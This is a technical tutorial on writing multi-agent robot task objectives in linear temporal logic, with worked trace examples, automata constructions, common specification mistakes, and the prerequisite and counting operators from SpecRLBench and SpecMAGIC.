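# Specifying multi-agent task objectives in linear temporal logic

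## Linear temporal logic and learning agents that share an environment

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must happen, and in what order, while a system runs. Its formulas combine statements about the present with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Computer scientists first used LTL to check programs. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Researchers in this field now also use LTL to set tasks, some for several agents at once.

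Suppose two robots, numbered 0 and 1, move about a walled floor with blue, green, magenta and yellow zones. Let b0 stand for "robot 0 is in blue", g1 for "robot 1 is in green", and so on. A user might want robot 0 to visit blue and then green, or robot 1 to keep out of magenta until robot 0 has reached green. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) simulates this floor as a test bed. The robots can be simple points that turn and roll, two-wheeled cars or four-legged "ants". They sense the zones and each other by LiDAR (ranging with laser light). Each episode places the zones at random and lasts at most 1,000 time steps.

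In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using temporal logic to verify programs, with particular attention to concurrent programs and to operating systems, which should answer every request and never halt. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008), a history of the field, calls that paper the "big bang" for the use of temporal logic in program correctness.

### Propositions, labels and traces

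An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each time step. The two robots and four colours give eight atomic propositions, which form the set AP = {b0, g0, m0, y0, b1, g1, m1, y1}.

A state of the environment contains much more than this, including positions, headings, speeds and the location of every zone. The labelling function L: S → 2^AP maps each state s to the set L(s) of atomic propositions true in s, where S is the set of states and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP (256 of them here). If robot 0 is in blue and robot 1 is on open floor, then L(s) = {b0}, whatever their speeds. A run of the system through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … yields the sequence of sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, which is called the trace.

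Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on its trace. So if the floor has two blue regions, and b0 is true when robot 0 is in either of them, no formula over these eight propositions can require the robots to meet in the same blue region. The designer would have to add propositions that distinguish the two regions.

The labelling function also has to be correct, because with faulty labels a team can satisfy its formula while failing the actual task. In SpecRLBench the labels are correct because the simulator checks the robots' true positions against the zones. A physical robot has to rely on sensors or a trained classifier. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that such detectors are rarely perfect, although most work in the area assumes they are. Their method keeps a probability for each event instead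 of a yes or no.

### Syntax and semantics

Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the grammar in its most economical form:

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here a is any atomic proposition, ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", X is "next" and U is "until". "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) follow from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. "Eventually", F φ, abbreviates true U φ, and "always", G φ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

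The exact meaning of a formula is relative to a position in an infinite trace. Write σ for the trace, σ(t) for the set of propositions true at step t, and σ, t ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step t of σ". Then:

- σ, t ⊨ a if a is in σ(t);
- σ, t ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold at t, and σ, t ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both φ and ψ hold at t;
- σ, t ⊨ X φ if φ holds at t + 1;
- σ, t ⊨ φ U ψ if there is some j ≥ t at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step k with t ≤ k < j;
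- σ, t ⊨ F φ if φ holds at some j ≥ t;
- σ, t ⊨ G φ if φ holds at every j ≥ t.

The whole trace satisfies φ if φ holds at step 0. For "φ until ψ" to hold at step t, ψ must hold at some step j; it is not enough for φ to hold for ever. The step j may equal t, so the present counts as part of the future. As Vardi notes, this convention is why LTL needs X as a separate operator.

Consider a trace in which robot 0 goes to blue and then to green, while robot 1 crosses magenta on its way to yellow:

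| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | b0 | b0, m1 | m1 | g0 | g0, y1 |

The first formula, F(b0 ∧ F g0), means "robot 0 is at some time in blue and, then or later, in green". The inner formula F g0 holds at every step of this trace, because g0 is true at that step or a later one. The conjunction b0 ∧ F g0 therefore holds wherever b0 does, at steps 1 and 2. Since these steps come after step 0, the trace satisfies the whole formula.

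The trace violates (¬m1) U g0, "robot 1 is out of magenta until robot 0 is in green". Here j must be a step at which g0 is true, and the earliest is step 4. Choosing j = 4 requires ¬m1 to hold at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, but it fails at 2 and 3, before robot 1 leaves magenta at step 4. A later j fails too, because steps 2 and 3 still come before it.

Guo and colleagues prefer formal languages to English instructions in SpecRLBench because English leaves room for interpretation. Even "blue, then green" is ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether robot 0 may pass through green before it has been to blue. F(b0 ∧ F g0) allows this, provided that the robot returns to green afterwards, while (¬g0) U (b0 ∧ F g0) forbids it. The English also doesn't specify whether the visit to green must come strictly later than the visit to blue. In the benchmark's variant with moving zones, zones can overlap for a while,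 and a robot standing in the overlap satisfies F(b0 ∧ F g0) in a single step. A user who objects to that can write F(b0 ∧ X F g0). None of these readings is correct in general, but the user has to choose one, and the formula records that choice.

### From one agent to a team

*SpecRLBench* describes two robots in standard LTL by adding an agent index to each proposition. In single-agent work, a typical proposition is "the agent is at the goal", the example given in *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for LTL tasks. With two agents, the index is needed to show which one "the agent" refers to. The operators keep their usual meaning, and they can make one robot's restrictions depend on the other's actions. For example, (¬m1) U g0 requires m1 to stay false until g0 is true, which restricts robot 1 until robot 0 has done something. A formula is local if it uses only one agent's propositions,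 as in F(b0 ∧ F g0), and global if it is a single formula that the whole team's trace must satisfy.

Labels can be defined separately for each agent or globally. In *SpecMAGIC*, a method for training teams on LTL tasks, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026) give each agent i its own propositions APᵢ and its own labelling function Lᵢ, which depends only on that agent's local state. The team's label is the union of the individual labels, so L(s) = L₀(s₀) ∪ L₁(s₁) for two robots. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) adds the explicit condition that no two agents share a proposition, which indexing the propositions by agent guarantees. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses one global labelling function over the state of the whole game, together with a list for each agent of the propositions allowed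 in its own obligations.

Separate labels are convenient because each robot can work out its own, but they are less expressive than a global labelling function. A global function can include the atomic proposition "the robots are within a metre of each other", but no individual Lᵢ can, because its truth depends on both robots' positions. Separate labels are just as expressive for zones, since "both robots are in yellow" can be written as y0 ∧ y1.

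### Markov games and the probability of success

A formula specifies which traces are acceptable, and the usual model of how a team produces traces is the Markov game. Hammond and colleagues define it as a tuple (N, S, A, T, γ, R), where N is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and A contains a set of actions for each agent. All the agents act at once at every step, and the transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and all of their actions. R contains a reward function for each agent, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A learning agent typically does not know T and has to learn about it by acting.

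A policy πᵢ gives, for each state, the probabilities with which agent i takes each of its actions. The joint policy π = (π₀, π₁) is the combination of all the agents' policies. Once π is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make: the game becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each run of the chain has a trace, and each trace either satisfies φ or does not. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run from a given starting state s satisfies φ:

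Pr^π(s ⊨ φ) = Pr^π({ρ : ρ ⊨ φ} | ρ begins in s)

where ρ ranges over infinite runs. To specify a task in LTL is, in most of this literature, to ask for a joint policy that makes this number as large as possible.

A small calculation shows what the number measures. Let the formula be (¬y0) U b0, "robot 0 reaches blue without touching yellow first", and suppose that robot 0 waits beside the blue zone. At each step its policy takes it into blue with probability 0.7, leaves it where it was with probability 0.2, and lets it slip into yellow with probability 0.1. If p is the satisfaction probability, then p = 0.7 + 0.2p, because after a step without movement the robot faces the same situation again. Hence p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Now let robot 1 loiter in the way, so that the three probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Then p = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The formula is local to robot 0, and robot 0's policy may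 not have changed at all, yet its chance of success has dropped. Satisfaction probability belongs to the joint policy. (In their multi-agent trials on SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues left collisions out of account, so robots there could not obstruct each other in this way.)

Two variations on the model are common. Robots seldom observe the full state, so SpecMAGIC uses a partially observable Markov game, in which each agent chooses its action from its own local observation. Guo and colleagues also omit R from the definition, because in their setting the team receives the formula only when it is deployed, and any rewards must be derived from the formula.

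### Automata and the missing memory

Deriving rewards from a formula is difficult because a standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose robot 0 should receive a reward of 1 for completing "blue, then green" and 0 otherwise. Two runs can end with the same step into green, from the same position at the same speed, even though the robot has visited blue in only one of them. The reward function receives identical inputs for that step and must return the same number, so it is wrong about one of the runs. Giving a reward of 1 for each step in blue and 1 for each step in green doesn't solve the problem, because a robot can then collect the maximum reward by staying in blue forever.

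The policy also lacks memory. Parac and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. The robot starts in cell (4, 6), steps left to the machine, steps back, and goes down two cells to the office. It has to go left on its first visit to (4, 6) and down on its second, but a policy that depends only on position must treat both visits alike.

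Both lack a record of how far the task has progressed, and a finite-state machine can keep one. For "blue, then green", three states are enough: q₀ ("blue still to come"), q₁ ("blue done, green to come") and q₂ ("finished"). The machine starts in q₀. At every time step it reads the current label, moves from q₀ to q₁ when b0 is true and from q₁ to q₂ when g0 is true, and otherwise stays put. (If the zones overlap and both propositions are true at once, F(b0 ∧ F g0) requires a direct move from q₀ to q₂.) The reward is 1 for the move into q₂ and 0 for everything else, so it depends only on the current pair of environment state and machine state.

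In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for single agents and showed that standard learning algorithms apply once the machine state is added to the environment state. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for objectives such a machine can encode, some optimal policy depends only on these two states, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of its history. However, the machine has finite memory, so it cannot encode a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note.

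A task that never ends has no final state to reach, so it needs a different definition of success, which a Büchi automaton provides. The automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a set of accepting states, and a transition relation δ that determines which states may follow the current one when the automaton reads a given set of propositions. Because δ may allow several successors, a trace can have more than one run. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if at least one run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

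An automaton for GF b0, "robot 0 is in blue infinitely often", needs only two states, the initial state q₀ and the accepting state q₁. From either state, it moves to q₁ if the label it reads contains b0 and to q₀ otherwise. On the trace in the table above, b0 is true only at steps 1 and 2, so the automaton visits q₁ twice, then stays in q₀ forever and rejects the trace. The same automaton with g0 in place of b0 enters q₁ at step 4, never leaves, and accepts.

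Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but the converse is false. For example, an automaton can check that b0 is true at every even-numbered step, whatever happens at the odd ones, and no LTL formula over b0 alone can express that. If some finite prefix of the trace settles whether the formula holds, the task can use a machine that stops after finitely many steps. Otherwise, it needs the Büchi condition.

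For a team, the environment state and automaton state together form the state of a larger Markov game, called the product game. The automaton reads the labels of the whole team, but a robot that sees only its own surroundings may not have all of them. A lone robot with reliable labels does not have this problem. Under (¬m1) U g0, for example, robot 1 is allowed to enter magenta as soon as robot 0 has reached green, but it may be unable to tell when this has happened. In the SpecRLBench trials, a central coordinator tracked the formula. Guo and colleagues concede that the methods they tested cannot handle tasks in which one agent must wait for another, because the agents cannot communicate.

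## Writing independent, cooperative and mixed goals

A team formula may give each robot its own task, require the robots to do something together, or combine the two. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo and colleagues call these independent, cooperative and mixed specifications. They test three formulas of each class on finite-horizon tasks, where a finite prefix of the trace determines whether the formula holds. A short trace such as ∅, {g1}, {b0, b1} lists the propositions that are true at each step, starting from step 0. No proposition is true after the last step listed.

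### Independent goals

One of the independent formulas is:

(¬(m0 ∨ y0) U (b0 ∧ F g0)) ∧ (¬(b1 ∨ g1) U (m1 ∧ F y1))

The part of the formula to the left of the middle ∧ constrains robot 0. There must be a step j at which robot 0 is in blue and F g0 holds, which means that robot 0 is in green at step j or later. At every step before j, robot 0 must be in neither magenta nor yellow. The right half has the same structure and requires robot 1 to reach magenta, to be in yellow at that step or later, and to stay out of blue and green until it is in magenta.

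Robot 0 must avoid magenta and yellow only before step j, so after visiting blue it may cross either one on its way to green.

The two halves share no propositions, so any trace of robot 0 that satisfies the left half can be merged step by step with any trace of robot 1 that satisfies the right half, and the result satisfies the whole formula. The robots' relative timing does not matter, so robot 1 may stand on open floor for 300 steps before it sets off. If the robots also cannot affect each other and choose their actions separately, the probability of satisfying the formula from a given starting state is the product of the individual probabilities. Two robots that each succeed with probability 0.875 both succeed with probability of about 0.77, and ten such robots all succeed with probability of about 0.26. A large team can therefore do badly at an independent goal even when there is nothing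 to coordinate.

Logical independence of this kind doesn't guarantee physical independence. If two robots face each other in a corridor too narrow for passing, with the blue zone behind robot 1 and the green zone behind robot 0, they cannot satisfy F b0 ∧ F g1, even though each robot could easily satisfy its own local formula if it were alone. A similar problem can arise with F b0 ∧ F b1 when the blue zone has room for only one robot. The robots could take turns, but robot 0 finishes its task as soon as it enters the zone, and F b0 doesn't require it to leave. If it stays there, robot 1 cannot complete its task.

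SpecRLBench avoids the problem by ignoring collisions. In *SpecMAGIC*, Guo and colleagues deal with it in training by penalising collisions, since they draw each robot's subtask at random and several robots may head for the same region. For teams of ten, they also enlarged the floor and the zones to make room. A designer could instead put the requirement into the formula by adding the clause G ¬c, where the proposition c means "the robots are touching". The goal is then no longer independent, because c depends on both robots' positions. The advantage is that a run with a collision counts as a failure in the satisfaction probability, which it doesn't if collisions are only penalised in training.

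Local formulas can also link the robots' behavior through shared time steps. All agents act in step, so (X X b0) ∧ (X X b1) requires both robots to be in blue at step 2, although each half refers to only one robot. The formulas in SpecRLBench don't use X, so they can't link the robots this way.

### Cooperative goals

A cooperative formula contains conditions on several agents at once. One example from SpecRLBench is:

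F((b0 ∧ b1) ∧ (¬(m0 ∨ m1) U ((y0 ∧ y1) ∧ F(g0 ∧ g1))))

The formula's leading F requires a step i at which both robots are in blue. From step i on, neither may be in magenta until some step j at which both are in yellow. At j or later, both must be in green at the same step. Between these meetings, the robots may separate and go anywhere, except into magenta between i and j.

The trace {m0}, {b0, b1}, {y0}, {y0, y1}, {m1}, {g0, g1} satisfies the formula, with i = 1 and j = 3. The visits to magenta at steps 0 and 4 do no harm, since they fall outside the stretch that the ban covers. If robot 0 were in magenta at step 2, this attempt would fail, but the robots could go back to blue together and start again. With F at the front, in fact, no mistake is ever final. Another of the cooperative formulas is less forgiving:

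¬(m0 ∨ m1) U ((b0 ∧ b1) ∧ (¬(y0 ∨ y1) U (g0 ∧ g1)))

Here, a single step in magenta before the robots have met in blue makes the task impossible. Two of the three cooperative formulas begin with F, which probably helps explain why the benchmark's cooperative tasks produced few violations.

In these formulas, b0 ∧ b1 must stand inside a single F, because giving each robot its own F makes the requirement much weaker. If the robots shuttle between blue and green in opposite phase, the trace alternates forever between {b0, g1} and {g0, b1}. Both robots visit blue repeatedly, so F b0 ∧ F b1 holds, but they are never there together. The table lists three possible meanings of "both robots go to blue", from weakest to strictest. The trace in each row satisfies that row's formula but none of the formulas below it.

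| Formula | Requirement | Example trace |
|---|---|---|
| F b0 ∧ F b1 | Each robot is in blue at some time | {b0}, {b1} |
| F(b0 ∧ b1) | Both robots are in blue at the same moment | {b0}, {b0, b1} |
| ¬(b0 ∨ b1) U (b0 ∧ b1) | Both robots enter blue for the first time at the same step | ∅, {b0, b1} |

The last two rows require different behavior from the robots. For F(b0 ∧ b1), the robot that arrives first can wait in the zone, but for a simultaneous arrival it has to wait outside and time its entry. SpecRLBench (Guo et al.) notes that such tasks may require communication between the agents.

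A designer also cannot tell from the robots' individual tasks whether they must finish together. In both of the first two rows, each robot's own task is to reach blue. Guo and colleagues' *SpecMAGIC* notes that, in training, the same local subtasks may belong to a specification that lets the robots finish separately or to one that requires them to finish together. It therefore trains each robot only on its own subtask and leaves simultaneity to a central planner.

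The distinction disappears with "always". G(¬m0 ∧ ¬m1) and G ¬m0 ∧ G ¬m1 are equivalent because both mean that each robot is outside magenta at every step. A formula can therefore look cooperative but be equivalent to an independent goal. Checking for this is useful because a goal that splits into local formulas is easier to assign to separate robots.

Robots can also be in blue at the same moment without being in the same place. Each colour has two zones on the SpecMAGIC floor, so b0 ∧ b1 is true even when the robots are in different blue zones. Zhang, Liu and Belta (2022), in *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping*, build location into the propositions. Their robots move between the vertices of a map and carry out service requests. An independent request belongs to a single robot. A shared request belongs to several, and is finished only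 if all of them carry it out at the same vertex at the same time step. A global clock synchronizes the robots, and every service takes exactly one time step. If σ stands for "the shared request is finished", F σ already requires the assigned robots to carry out the request together at one vertex. However, F σ doesn't show that the task takes several robots, so a reader has to look up the definition of σ to find out.

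### Mixed goals

A mixed goal combines local conditions with joint ones, as in this formula from SpecRLBench:

(¬y0 U (b0 ∧ F g0)) ∧ (¬b1 U g1) ∧ (¬(y0 ∨ y1) U (b0 ∧ b1))

Robot 0's clause requires it to reach blue without entering yellow first, and to be in green then or later. Robot 1's clause requires it to reach green without entering blue first. The joint clause requires both robots to be in blue at the same time, and to stay out of yellow until then.

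Consider the trace ∅, {g1}, {b0, b1}, {g0}:

- Robot 0's clause holds with j = 2. Robot 0 is in blue at step 2 and in green at step 3, and it is not in yellow at steps 0 and 1.
- Robot 1's clause holds with j = 1. Robot 1 is in green at step 1, and it is not in blue at step 0.
- The joint clause holds with j = 2. Both robots are in blue at step 2, and neither is in yellow at steps 0 and 1.

The formula is therefore true by step 3, and nothing that happens afterwards can change this.

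Now suppose robot 1 goes to blue too early, giving the trace ∅, {b1}, {g1}, {b0, b1}, {g0}. Robot 0's clause and the joint clause still hold, but robot 1's clause fails because robot 1 is in blue at step 1, before it first reaches green at step 2. From step 1 onwards the satisfaction probability is zero whatever the robots do, even though robot 0 did not cause the violation and the other two clauses can still be satisfied.

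The joint clause and robot 1's clause also combine to impose an ordering that neither imposes alone. The joint clause requires robot 1 to be in blue, and robot 1's clause keeps it out of blue until it is in green, so robot 1 must visit green before the meeting (or at the same step, if the zones overlap). If robot 0 reaches blue first, it has to wait there or come back later.

The prohibition ¬y0 in robot 0's clause is redundant, because the joint clause already keeps robot 0 out of yellow until the meeting in blue, and robot 0's first visit to blue cannot be later than that meeting. Robot 0's clause can therefore be simplified to F(b0 ∧ F g0).

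The formula may also be weaker than its author intended, because it doesn't require robot 0 to visit green after the robots meet in blue. The trace {b0}, {g0, g1}, {b0, b1} satisfies all three clauses, although robot 0 visits green only before the meeting. A designer who wants robot 0 to visit green afterwards has to put that requirement inside the joint clause: ¬(y0 ∨ y1) U (b0 ∧ b1 ∧ F g0).

Joint conditions can also place the robots in different regions. Another of the mixed formulas contains F((b0 ∧ g1) ∧ F(g0 ∧ m1)), which requires robot 0 to be in blue while robot 1 is in green and, at that moment or later, robot 0 to be in green while robot 1 is in magenta.

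### Leaving open who does the job

So far every condition has named the robot that must fulfil it. With disjunction, a condition can be met by either robot. The formula F b0 ∨ F b1 holds as soon as either robot has been in blue, and it is equivalent to F(b0 ∨ b1). It also allows both robots to go there.

When a formula doesn't specify which robot does what, someone or something has to decide. In SpecRLBench, the team receives one formula for the whole system, and the method under test must allocate the work. Guo and colleagues convert the formula to an automaton and follow its shortest path to acceptance, but they concede that this may not give the best allocation. With F b0 ∨ F b1, for example, either robot can complete the task in one move of the automaton by reaching blue, so the two paths are equally short even if one robot is beside the zone and the other is across the floor.

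The position of a disjunction affects what a formula requires. In ¬g0 U ((b0 ∨ m0) ∧ (¬g0 U y0)), which is half of another independent formula in the benchmark, the choice is between two zones for the same robot. Position also matters with temporal operators, because F distributes over "or" but G does not. G(b0 ∨ b1) requires at least one robot to be in blue at every step, so the robots may take turns, whereas G b0 ∨ G b1 requires one of them to stay there forever.

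Explicit disjunctions soon become long for larger teams. "At least two of the ten robots are in blue at the same time" takes 45 alternatives, one for each pair, so counting operators are useful abbreviations.

### Common mistakes

Experience with LTL only partly protects against errors. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights, into formulas. In two rounds of the survey, students got 47% of the formulas wrong, and researchers who had met LTL before got 28% wrong. The researchers did better at translating formulas into English, with 15% of their answers wrong. In a later paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report that people at a specialist symposium got about a third of their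 formulas wrong. These participants were in a hurry, and some of the questions concerned a variant of LTL for finite traces. But the sentences were far simpler than any of the team tasks above, so there is little reason to expect designers of team formulas to make fewer mistakes.

People often read an order into a plain conjunction. The slides for Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) show the formula F(Red) ∧ F(Green) and a trace in which green comes before red. The trace satisfies the formula, and the mistaken answer is that it fails because green comes first. Similarly, F b0 ∧ F b1 doesn't require robot 0 to reach blue first.

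Nesting the operators is not always enough to enforce an order, since F(b0 ∧ F g0) still allows a visit to green before blue. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) treats visits in a fixed order as a common source of such errors. To address them, it provides a catalogue of 22 tested templates drawn from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature.

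Misplaced brackets can also change a formula's meaning. Greenman and colleagues list writing (x U y) ∧ F z in place of x U (y ∧ F z) among the typical errors in the 2022 surveys. With this error, robot 0's half of the independent formula would become (¬(m0 ∨ y0) U b0) ∧ F g0. The trace {g0}, {b0} satisfies this version, although robot 0 never goes to green after blue.

Leaving out brackets is just as risky. SpecRLBench prints the stricter cooperative formula without brackets around its inner "until", as ¬(m0 ∨ m1) U ((b0 ∧ b1) ∧ ¬(y0 ∨ y1) U (g0 ∧ g1)). By the usual convention, U binds more tightly than ∧, so the formula has its intended meaning. If a program or a reader groups the ∧ first, the inner part becomes ((b0 ∧ b1) ∧ ¬(y0 ∨ y1)) U (g0 ∧ g1). The trace ∅, {g0, g1} then satisfies the formula, so the agents no longer have to meet in blue.

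The most common error in writing formulas in the 2022 surveys was omitting G. "The robots are never in magenta together" is written G ¬(m0 ∧ m1). Without the G, the formula restricts only step 0. It is also easy to write G ¬(m0 ∨ m1) by mistake, which keeps both robots out of magenta entirely instead of letting them use it one at a time.

English speakers bring several expectations to "until" that LTL doesn't share. Many people forget that x U y requires y to happen, as did nine of the eleven students Greenman and colleagues interviewed. For example, robot 1 violates ¬b1 U g1 if it stays on open floor for ever, even though the clause looks like only a prohibition.

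In the mixed formula, the avoidance condition ¬(y0 ∨ y1) only has to hold until the robots meet in blue, although a reader may also expect it to last. Both robots may drive into yellow afterwards. Menghi and colleagues have separate patterns for avoiding a place until something happens, avoiding it from then on, and avoiding it always. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) likewise has one template for "avoid", G ¬a, and another for "avoid until", ¬a U τ, where τ is the condition that ends the avoidance. If yellow is dangerous throughout, the formula also needs the clause G ¬(y0 ∨ y1).

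People also disagree about whether x can stay true in x U y once y becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast a reading in which x must become false at that moment with one in which it need not. LTL has the second reading, which can matter with two robots. Suppose robot 0 should hold the blue zone until robot 1 arrives, and the designer writes b0 U b1. The formula is satisfied by the trace {b0}, {b0}, {b1}, where robot 0 has left by the time robot 1 is in blue, and also by {b0}, {b0, b1}, where they overlap. If they have to overlap, the formula should be b0 U (b0 ∧ b1). If robot 0 must be out when robot 1 comes in, it should be b0 U (¬b0 ∧ b1).

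Finally, some conjunctions have no satisfying trace. For a light that alternates between on and off, some respondents in the later surveys wrote G(blue ∧ X ¬blue), which requires the light to be both on and off at step 1. A team formula can become contradictory when someone tries to fix it. For example, a writer who notices that the avoidance requirement lapses might add G ¬(y0 ∨ y1) to every task, including the cooperative one in which the robots must meet in yellow.

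Even specialists find it difficult to judge such cases by eye. Greenman and colleagues describe G(Red) U (¬Red), a common wrong answer in the 2022 surveys, as unsatisfiable. But a trace in which the red light is off at step 0 satisfies it, because the "until" is then fulfilled immediately and G(Red) never has to hold.

A program can test whether a formula has a satisfying trace, but the test does not account for the layout of the floor unless the formula describes it. For example, (¬b1 U g1) ∧ (¬g1 U (b0 ∧ b1)) requires that robot 1 not be in blue before it has been in green, and not be in green before it has met robot 0 in blue. The program will report that the formula is satisfiable and may return the trace {b0, b1, g1}, in which robot 1 is in blue and green at once. This is impossible if the zones are fixed and separate, and adding G ¬(b1 ∧ g1) to describe such a floor makes the formula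 unsatisfiable. If the zones can move and overlap, that description is false, and the robots may be able to do the task. Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools should show users example traces, and here a single trace would be enough to alert the designer to the problem.

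## Prerequisites and headcounts between agents

Two requirements recur in team tasks and are awkward to write in plain LTL. One robot may have to do something before another acts, or a certain number of robots may have to do something, no matter which ones. In SpecMAGIC, Guo and colleagues add the operators Req and EachReq for prerequisites, and Sync and Async for headcounts. A team formula in their language is a conjunction of one local LTL formula for each robot, a prerequisite formula and a count formula. One of their examples, for robots numbered 1 and 2, is:

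(¬b1 U m1) ∧ (¬y2 U b2) ∧ (m1 Req b2) ∧ Sync[{1, 2}, g, 2]

Robot 1 must reach magenta without entering blue first, and robot 2 must reach blue without entering yellow first. The Req clause keeps robot 1 out of magenta until robot 2 reaches blue. The Sync clause requires both robots to be in green at the same time at some point in the run.

### Req: a prerequisite for the first occurrence

The formula α Req β holds if β is true at some step t and α is false at every step before t. It translates to (¬α) U β, so (¬m1) U g0 can be written m1 Req g0. Both α and β may combine atomic propositions with "not", "and" and "or", but may not contain temporal operators.

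Guo and colleagues give the example of a guard robot that must inspect an area before another robot enters. Let i0 stand for "robot 0 is inspecting the store room" and e1 for "robot 1 is in the store room". Under ¬e1 U i0, robot 0 must inspect the room even if robot 1 never enters, because "until" requires its right-hand side to happen. A designer who wants to require an inspection only if robot 1 enters needs ¬e1 W i0, which uses the weak until, W, where φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

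Req also lets robot 1 enter at the same step as the inspection. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, ran into this problem when planning routes for ten robots in a simulated emergency. A fragile bridge had to stay empty until robots had inspected it from both sides. In the first plan, a robot drove onto the bridge at step 11, the same step as the inspection. This satisfied the "until", but the plan would have broken the rule if the inspection had run late. When Sahin and colleagues required the plan to work even if the robots drifted up to two steps apart, the bridge stayed empty until step 13.

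Prerequisites can form chains, as in this formula from the SpecMAGIC tests:

(b0 Req g1) ∧ (b0 Req b2) ∧ (g1 Req g0) ∧ (b2 Req y1)

Robot 0 may not enter blue until robot 1 has been in green and robot 2 has been in blue. Robot 1 may not enter green until robot 0 reaches green, and robot 2 may not enter blue until robot 1 reaches yellow. All four prerequisites must happen, so the formula requires every robot to act. Only robot 0's visit to blue (b0) is optional, unless robot 0's own task requires it.

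A task can be achievable even if its prerequisites form a loop. Under (b0 Req b1) ∧ (b1 Req b0), neither robot may reach blue before the other, and both must reach it. They must therefore first enter blue at the same step, as ¬(b0 ∨ b1) U (b0 ∧ b1) also requires.

### EachReq: a prerequisite for every occurrence

In a warehouse, one robot may have to confirm that an item is in stock before another retrieves it. Let c0 stand for "robot 0 is confirming the stock" and r1 for "robot 1 is retrieving an item". Under r1 Req c0, a single confirmation covers all later retrievals, while r1 EachReq c0 requires a new one before each retrieval.

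An unbroken run of steps at which α is true counts as one occurrence. Under this definition, whenever an occurrence of α begins at step t, β must have been true at some earlier step t′, and α must have been false from t′ through t − 1. The table applies both definitions to short traces. No proposition is true after the last step listed.

| Trace | r1 Req c0 | r1 EachReq c0 |
|---|---|---|
| {c0}, {r1}, {c0}, {r1} | holds | holds |
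| {c0}, {r1}, ∅, {r1} | holds | fails |
| {c0}, {r1}, {c0, r1}, ∅, {r1} | holds | fails |
| ∅ | fails | holds |
| {c0, r1} | holds | fails |

In the third trace, robot 0 makes its second confirmation while robot 1 is still busy with the first retrieval, so that confirmation doesn't count towards the next retrieval. The fourth trace has no retrieval, so there is nothing for EachReq to check.

The LTL translation of α EachReq β is:

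(¬α W β) ∧ G((α ∧ X ¬α) → X(¬α W β))

The part before the middle ∧ covers the first occurrence of α. The rest requires that when an occurrence ends, α stays false from the next step until β is true. The untils have to be weak because a strong until would require a confirmation even if robot 1 never retrieved anything, and another after its last retrieval. Guo and colleagues define the weak until, W, alongside this translation.

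The translation still doesn't quite match the definition. In the last trace in the table, the confirmation and the retrieval coincide at step 0. This trace does not satisfy the definition, because no confirmation came earlier, but it does satisfy the translation. ¬r1 W c0 holds immediately because c0 is true at step 0, and the rest holds because robot 1 never retrieves anything afterwards. The two versions differ only when the first β after the previous occurrence of α comes at the step where the next occurrence of α begins.

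This small difference has a large effect when prerequisites form a loop. Under the definition, (α EachReq β) ∧ (β EachReq α) prevents either event from ever happening, because whichever came first would lack its prerequisite. The translation allows both if they first happen at the same time. Replacing β with β ∧ ¬α in both places makes the translation match the definition. Guo and colleagues build their automata with Spot, a software library that works from LTL formulas, so their robots presumably had to satisfy only the looser translation.

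When several robots retrieve items, the confirmations they need depend on whether the formula joins the robots with "or" or constrains each one separately. In (r1 ∨ r2) EachReq c0, overlapping retrievals count as one occurrence, so robot 2 may start without a new confirmation while robot 1 is still at work. If robot 1 has finished and both robots have paused, robot 2 needs a new confirmation. With (r1 EachReq c0) ∧ (r2 EachReq c0), one confirmation can serve one retrieval by each robot, whether or not the retrievals overlap. Neither formula guarantees one confirmation per item. Both also concern only what comes before a retrieval, whereas a response constraint, G(a → F b), requires an action at the same time or later.

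### Sync and Async: counting robots

Sync[I, α, k] requires that, at some step, at least k robots in the set I satisfy α together. Async[I, α, k] requires at least k robots in I to satisfy α at some time, possibly at different steps. The condition α carries no robot number here, and αᵢ is the copy of it for robot i. One formula from the tests combines three counts:

Sync[{0, 1, 2}, g, 2] ∧ Async[{0, 1}, y, 1] ∧ Async[{1, 2}, m, 1]

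At some moment, two of the three robots must be in green. Robot 0 or robot 1 must visit yellow, and robot 1 or robot 2 must visit magenta. Robot 1 could make both visits.

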